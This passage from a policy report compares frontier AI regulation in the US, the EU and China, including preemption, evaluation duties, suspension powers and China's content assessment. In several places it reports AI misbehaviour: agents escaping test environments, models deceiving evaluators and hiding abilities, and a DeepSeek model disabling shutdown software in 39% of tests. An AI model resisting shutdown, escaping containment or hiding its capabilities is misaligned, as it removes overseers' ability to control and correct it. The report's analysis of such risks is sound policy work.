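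In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter ban in a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call could not tell from the draft's text how that differed from preemption. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

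In return, the draft would have given the American institute a basis in statute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the institute, ten times its present budget.

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they replaced the three-year freeze with a narrower but permanent clause. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set terms for what they buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although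 the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

This clause covers any evaluation "by a person other than its developer" and any requirement to give access to a model or its weights for that purpose. California therefore could not create its own version of the British institute and give it a right to test models for catastrophic risks.

The clause also removes more than the bill replaces. It protects everyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, and the audits only to large developers. A company that reached a dangerous capability with less compute would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to have an audit. Section 9 also has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange an audit, so SB 53's duties could be gone for much of that year before their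 federal replacements applied.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep rules more protective than the federal law but override weaker ones. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, for example, but a state could require reports within 24 hours. The comparison would be harder when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether a state law requiring an audit every two years with a test of the model is more protective than a yearly audit without a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full text.

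### Challenging state laws without Congress

On 11 December 2025, without waiting for a statute, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose part of their federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier models. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which its general consumer protection powers would override some state AI rules, such as Colorado's AI law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group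 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration has had more success with pressure than with court rulings. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any judge ruled. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

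The main constitutional argument against state frontier laws comes from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long read into it a limit on the states that applies even when Congress has not acted. Under this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade in a way that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

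Opponents of state AI laws argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country. They say that if California sets conditions on how a company trains or tests that model, Texans get a model made under California's rules, and if a second state sets different conditions, complying with both could be impossible.

The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers said California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The court upheld the ban and declined to treat a law as invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

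Disclosure laws such as SB 53 should survive a challenge under that decision, because they treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike and a developer can publish one framework for every state. A challenge would be stronger against a state that required its own test before release, especially if a second state required an incompatible one. No state has required such a test, and no court appears to have ruled on a frontier AI law.

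### One national rule or many

Companies say that a single standard would be cheaper and clearer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate deserves little weight because it depends on the association's own assumptions. The bill counts are more reliable, but they include bills on everything from deepfakes to chatbots. Only three states regulate frontier developers, and their laws are similar. The argument that a patchwork of state laws hurts small businesses is also weak here, because the main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million.

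The better argument for a national rule is that testing a model for help with weapons requires classified information and cleared staff that no state has. A dangerous model also threatens people in every state, so it makes little sense for Illinois to have a test that Indiana lacks. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote Utah's bill, said at a December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

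The case for state action is largely that the states have acted and Congress has not. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" and said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing it. State laws also produce evidence that Congress can use. If Illinois' audits prove useless, Congress can learn that before deciding whether to require them nationwide.

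Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that preemption would turn the states' floor into a "federal ceiling". If Congress set a weak standard and then failed to update it, states could not strengthen it. This seems a serious danger, given how rarely Congress has passed any AI law. A federal law that required models to be tested, but let states add disclosure and audit rules above a federal minimum, would capture most of the benefit of national expertise without this risk. Companies would still face some variation in disclosure and audit rules between states, but the extra cost should be small compared with what they spend on training.

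### Should a failed test block release?

On 10 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" that transparency was no longer enough. He wrote that frontier models should undergo technical testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do, and that the government should have the power to block or reverse the release of those that fail. He proposed the Federal Aviation Administration as one model for the regulator. According to Turan (2026), he cited the recent discovery that frontier models pose "very real risks" to cybersecurity, and expected that biological risks and risks from autonomous AI might follow.

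Unless the government can block a release, a company can get a terrible evaluation result and release the model anyway. The people who might be harmed never agreed to that risk, and fining the company afterwards does not help them. Acting only after release also does not work for open-weight models, since no one can recall them.

Delay is the most common objection. A developer can lose its lead over rivals in a month's wait, and people go without useful tools, including some that find security flaws. Waiting would also slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Gottheimer's bill limits the delay by setting a fixed period, with automatic release if the government is late, but this would allow some models to be released untested. A less risky rule would let the government ask a court for more time if it had already found evidence of danger.

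The political objection, which is harder to answer, is that an official who can block a model can punish a company for criticising the president or reward one for supporting him. Two days after Amodei's essay, the government used a different power to make Anthropic cut off access to two models and never published its reasons. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that using old and legally doubtful powers "with no due process for the affected company" is a serious problem that Congress should fix. On this view, a blocking power with clear limits could leave developers better protected than they are now.

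The FRONTIER Act has the most developed limits on suspending a model. The Commerce Secretary could do so only if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days.

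The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have stopped the June letter to Anthropic, but the government could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from China.

These limits still leave room for abuse. The power belongs to a political appointee, who must consult the new under secretary for AI security but can overrule them. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A provisional order lasting 19 days, as long as Anthropic's models were offline, would end before a judge could ask whether the Secretary had any evidence. Requiring an independent evaluator to confirm the danger within a few days would protect better against abuse, and would fit Amodei's condition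 that outsiders assess the model first.

The strongest objection to any rule requiring a model to pass a test before release is that the science of evaluation is immature. Aviation regulators know how much stress a wing can take and how to measure it, but AI evaluators have no comparable theory, as METR's three very different time horizons for one model showed. A pass mark would therefore be arbitrary, and it might block a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

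However, tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If an evaluator watches a model take over a well-defended network, or help a novice through the difficult steps of making a weapon, that finding still stands even if other tests are uncertain. So a government could reasonably block a release when testers demonstrate a specific and severe danger that the developer's safeguards do not prevent, without requiring developers to prove their models safe. Like every other system, this would miss dangers that nobody manages to demonstrate.

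A power over release would also not address harm that occurs before release, as in the Hugging Face attack. Unlike Gottheimer's review, the FRONTIER Act's orders would cover development and internal use as well.

### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 dies and must be reintroduced. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then.

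The Democratic majorities make hearings and subpoenas almost certain, since these need no Republican votes. A House vote on a bill that requires audits and sets a federal minimum standard, which states could exceed, also looks more likely. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal minimum. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will be in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the intelligence committee, has proposed a NIST-led process for testing models.

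Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to pass one. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. They are 11 short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

Trump has not said he would veto these bills, but his June order disclaimed any compulsory licensing, and his administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrides state laws. Trahan's rewrite gives him little of that. The most likely compromise is probably the one she and Obernolte started with, federal duties in exchange for preemption of state laws, but many Democrats now have less reason to accept it. A narrow bill on cyber or biological testing might have a better chance because Republicans have co-sponsored several of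 the current proposals and it could avoid the question of preemption.

Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah, so more states may require frameworks or audits before Congress decides whether to let them.

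## How does the European Union require and conduct evaluations?

The European Union already has most of the powers that Congress is debating. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to test those models itself and have them taken off the European market. The Act does not expressly require developers to bring in outsiders for their own evaluations, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to do so.

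### Models with systemic risk

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company, European or foreign, that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, so it catches some models that are well behind the frontier. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model. It can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI.)

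The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, and it has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. It can raise or lower the threshold without new legislation, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would only let US officials raise theirs.

### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

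The duty to evaluate models does not mention outside evaluators. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act but create no duties, refers to internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. This suggests the legislators would accept either.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

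### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The code's most important sentence on external testing, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the signatories' internal tests.

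The first draft named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, as a possible tester before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Under the final text, signatories instead choose the evaluators and must explain their choice to the AI Office. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to worry about letting signatories choose their own evaluators.

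Signatories of the Code must always assess four risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, so the Code is broader than the American review of cyber capabilities.

A signatory preparing to release a new flagship model would find evaluators who have the right expertise and can keep its secrets, and would give them adequate access. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the model's internal activations, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access. This is close to what the British institute asks for.

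The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. It must leave a safety margin in case the testers missed something the model can do. If the risks are not acceptable, the company has promised not to release the model until it has reduced them.

By the day of release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, whether and how their input affected its decision to proceed, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples reveal little about a test with hundreds of runs, but the AI Office can ask for more.

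After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

That limit covers only access after release. When the Model Report includes findings from evaluators who tested the model before release, it must comply with existing confidentiality obligations. Such obligations can be significant. METR's agreement with OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave the company a right to block some conclusions.

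### How wide are the exceptions?

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed, or if the signatory has tried and failed to find qualified evaluators.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, calls the first exception "pretty broad ranging". It gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (the names of Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it need not start again for Sonnet. This seems reasonable because the smaller model can usually do less.

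According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks. A new flagship model that does much better than its predecessors on tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore not qualify, and outside testing matters most for such models.

The exception is riskier when the concern is how a model behaves, because benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do. OpenAI and AISI disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits better than its predecessor. Astra is so much more capable than that model that OpenAI could hardly have called the two similarly safe on cyber risk. But a company could overrate the behaviour of a modest update, and under the exception no outsider would check. The company must justify its comparison in the Model Report, which the AI Office may not see until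 release day.

The second exception depends on how hard the company looks for evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's summary uses the phrase "reasonable efforts". If a developer offers the few capable organisations only a week and a restrictive contract, they may all decline. The developer would then have to explain to the AI Office why it had found no one. Anthropic and OpenAI would find that difficult, because they now have evaluators working inside their companies. A small developer, or one looking for private experts on nuclear weapons, could give a more plausible explanation.

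So the exceptions look narrow for a large company's new flagship and fairly wide for everything else.

### Who signed, and what it means

The benefit of signing the Code is mostly practical. The company and the AI Office can work from the same detailed text, and the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. However, the Code's objectives state that even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the law, but it will have trouble showing that it met Article 55 some other way. This arrangement is meant to last until European technical standards replace it.

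Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, but that is the chapter on evaluation. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

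A company that doesn't sign can still show compliance "through other appropriate methods", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta's complaint has some merit on external testing. Meta could give the Commission thorough internal test results and argue that Article 55 requires nothing more. The Commission could reply that an evaluation has to reflect the state of the art, and that internal tests alone no longer do because most leading developers have promised external ones. No court appears to have decided the point. The Commission can test a non-signatory's model itself either way.

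### The Commission's powers, step by step

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, whether or not they signed the Code. The AI Office exercises most of them in practice.

The European Commission will usually start by requesting information. *Article 91*, in the Commission's current text, lets it request the documents that the AI Act requires providers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge a provider's compliance without reliable information about its models.

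If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's current text of *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, even if it does not suspect that the provider has broken any rule. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The second kind of evaluation may follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and it can ask the Commission to demand information it needs. An alert gives outside experts a formal way to press for a test, though the AI Office doesn't have to conduct one. The voluntary British and American arrangements have no obvious equivalent.

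*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the practical rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and host computers, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, depending on what the test needs. This access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the test. No private evaluator is publicly known to have this much access. Even METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see the model's architecture.

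The Commission may appoint independent experts to conduct evaluations. It can choose them from a standing list drawn up after an open call, take them directly from the scientific panel, or hire them by public tender. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership or staff and any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Read strictly, this would count against most people who know how to test frontier models, since METR, Apollo Research and others work under agreements with developers. The rule does not ban such contracts, so the Commission will sometimes have to choose between independence and experience.

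Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's current text, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding.

The article lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but oddly does not mention Article 55, which requires evaluations. The Commission therefore has no clear power to order a provider to carry out a missing evaluation. It can fine the provider, run the test itself, or restrict the model, though a restriction would be drastic if nobody knew the model to be dangerous.

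The European Commission can also fine providers that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, mislead the Commission, ignore a corrective measure or refuse access for an evaluation. *Article 101*, in the Commission's current text, sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has shown under another law that it will fine large American companies. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

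### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. This is similar to the British approach, except that the company knows what the AI Office can do if the talks fail.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* as 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, so his date is probably right. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

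According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. One covered security, the monitoring of models after release, and independent external evaluations, so outside testing was among the first things the AI Office asked about. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing safety information from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but this report may have treated the two sets as one.

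Companies appear to have been required to answer the requests, even though these were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, a model's provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The title creates some doubt because, according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, but those rules are separate from the ones for models.

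In September, after AI agents had escaped their test environments, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. According to etailment, the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission would not discuss particular models.

The AI Office has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating agents. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission says the office has "the structures and competencies" it needs, but its account of them omits the number of evaluators, so it is hard to tell whether the office could run a test as demanding as AISI's.

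By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, any corrective measure against a model, or any fine under Article 101. Four months is a short time, and testing a model before the secure environments were ready could have caused the sort of accident that the AI Office was asking companies about. The first evaluation will show more than the requests have about whether Article 92 works. If it does, the AI Office should not have to spend months arguing for access to a model, as ENISA did with Anthropic over Mythos.

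### Release without approval

A provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Signatories send the Model Report by release day. If the AI Office thinks they are acting in good faith, they can send a shorter interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days after release, when millions of people may already be using the model.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The Act does cover these models, as Arab 48 notes, while the American framework reportedly leaves them out.

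Virkkunen answers that the EU has enough tools and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The AI Office does get some warning, because providers must notify it of a systemic-risk model during development and signatories must finalise the safety framework that applies to the model at least two weeks before release. Defenders of the Act can also argue, as American critics of release tests do, that such tests cause delay and rely on arbitrary pass marks.

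The July rules also give the Commission something close to a power to block a release. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must also find prima facie (at first sight) that the provider has infringed the Act. This requires knowing a good deal about a model that people outside the company may never have used. Since Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, a developer could argue that the Commission had no right to create this power in rules meant to fill in procedural details.

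### Models used only inside a company

The Act excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its successor could say that this use is research.

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer can't rely on it when running its daily business on an unreleased model. The developer could still argue that it was doing research, or that it was using the model only outside the EU, for example in California.

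The internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face looks more like research than a service. Yet Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. OpenAI may have thought the Act required it to, or it may only have been cautious.

The Code covers more than the Act clearly does. Signatories promise to run lighter tests throughout development, and to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. But the lighter tests do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations, and only the full evaluations involve outside evaluators. The only fixed deadline for a full assessment is the model's release, so a company could use a model internally for a year before any outsider tested it.

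### National security

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU had little choice but to exclude them, because its treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that civilians can also buy.

The Code lets signatories redact parts of the Model Report if national security laws that apply to them require it. For an American developer, the redactions could include the results of a classified NSA test under Trump's June order. The Commission might then learn least about the cyber capabilities that most worried the US government.

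The Commission could respond by testing the model itself under Article 92. But in Europe, the member states' security services hold most of the secret knowledge such a test needs. The treaties do not oblige a member state to hand over information if it thinks doing so would harm its essential security interests, so the Commission would have to ask member states for help.

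## What do China, South Korea, Japan and other countries require?

China has more frontier developers than any country except the United States, and it requires a security assessment before most chatbots reach the public. The assessment mainly covers the content of a model's output. South Korea has had a law on very large models since January 2026, but the law lets developers assess their own models. Japan relies on advice and cooperation.

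### China's security assessment

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which several ministries issued in July 2023. The earlier *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, collected in AGORA, would have required every company to submit a security assessment to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering generative AI to the public. Article 17 of the final Measures limits this duty to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots.

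The company offering the service has to assess it and file details of its algorithms with the regulator. Under rules from 2018, it can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Officials then review the paperwork, and the CAC's local offices have also put questions to models before accepting a filing. A company needs the filing to launch, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the system as a licensing regime. Officials can also inspect providers under Article 19, according to the summary in Azizi Search's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

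The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. They exclude research and development, and business tools that the public cannot use. A company could therefore train a model with dangerous capabilities and use it internally without an assessment under Article 17. Publishing a model's weights for download doesn't obviously count as offering a service, though most Chinese developers also run a chatbot, which does.

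### The question bank

The assessment is based on the technical standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how the test works.

The company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a bad answer. The questions must cover 31 types of risk, with at least 50 on each of the 17 types that concern politics, public morals or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. The company updates the bank at least once a month.

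Staff then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and judge the answers. The company draws at least 1,000 more, and software judges those answers using keywords or a classifier. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test covers the model's own output, before any filtering by the finished service.

The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It tests the model on at least 300 from each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

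The legal force of these numbers varies. The Interim Measures are binding, but the standard is recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. The 90% pass rate is in the body of the standard, while the size of the question banks, the samples and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". A company that ignored them would still risk having its filing rejected, because the standard exists partly to support filing. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

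### A test of content

The first of the 31 risks is incitement to subvert state power. Others include separatism, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, breaches of copyright and privacy, and answers that are wrong or useless in fields such as medicine. The list does not include help with biological weapons, hacking ability, or a model escaping its operators' control.

An evaluator could put a question about explosives under "terrorism", but the test would only show whether the model refuses, not whether its instructions would work. The standard requires companies to check for backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to control a model) and to watch for malicious inputs. These checks protect the model from attackers but don't measure how much the model could help them.

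A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for tests of dangerous capabilities. The harm may be tolerable if 100 answers in 1,000 are rude or politically unwelcome, but a single answer containing a working recipe for a nerve agent could be enough for a terrorist.

China's police have criticised this emphasis on content too. On 6 December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on its inspections of AI services that had filed or registered. According to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the bureau found that most operators still put their resources into making models produce fewer wrong statements, and had little verifiable control over where outputs and data went. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. The bureau said that filing was an entry procedure and did not prove safety (Lianhe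 Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*). Many companies had wrongly assumed that building a product on a model someone else had filed excused them from registering and assessing their own service.

### What China has added on dangerous capabilities

China's recent documents pay much more attention to dangerous capabilities, but most of them are guidance.

China's main statutory change is an article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed on 28 October 2025. The article covers ethics, risk monitoring and assessment, and support for the industry, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. It describes what the state will do and doesn't oblige developers to have their models tested.

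The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a more detailed risk framework every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance, most recently on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The first said that a future AI might copy itself and seek power. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes problems that had since appeared in real models, including deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities, refusing to shut down, and breaking out of a test into outside systems. It says this behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. It also says that outsiders find it hard to audit the safeguards of closed models and that users can remove the safeguards from open ones.

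The framework therefore describes much the same dangers as the British institute's reports, though it is guidance. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* explains that Chinese officials expect such frameworks to shape national standards, then rules for each industry, and finally what companies do. The article also describes a new five-level risk scale.

AI agents may be the first area where this produces a firm obligation. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to better detect and stop improper behaviour by agents. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Companies would have to follow that standard, unlike the one for chatbots, but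 it is not yet known whether it will require outside testing. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* adds that a Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

### Who tests for these capabilities in China

State-backed institutes have tested models for dangerous capabilities, but no published rule requires developers to wait for the results. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models that are now well behind the frontier. The tests covered cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory found that no model had crossed its "red lines", but could not rule out that most had crossed a lower warning line for biological and chemical risks.

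More recently, Fangcun Yueqian, a company that two institutes at Tsinghua University helped set up in January 2026, ran 34 tests on several DeepSeek models, including one updated on 17 October. When warned of an approaching shutdown, that model tried to disable the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It also often appeared to detect that it was being tested. etnet's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026) reports that the evaluator took no money, free computing power or internal access from any developer. This made it more independent than most Western evaluators, but it also meant testing a model that the public was already using.

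Developers have also made voluntary promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.AI) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a government-backed industry alliance's commitments, which included red-teaming. Neither set of commitments is enforceable.

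China has not proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

### The draft export ban

China's most direct restriction on dangerous capabilities may come from export law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that are banned or need a licence. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or replicating itself.

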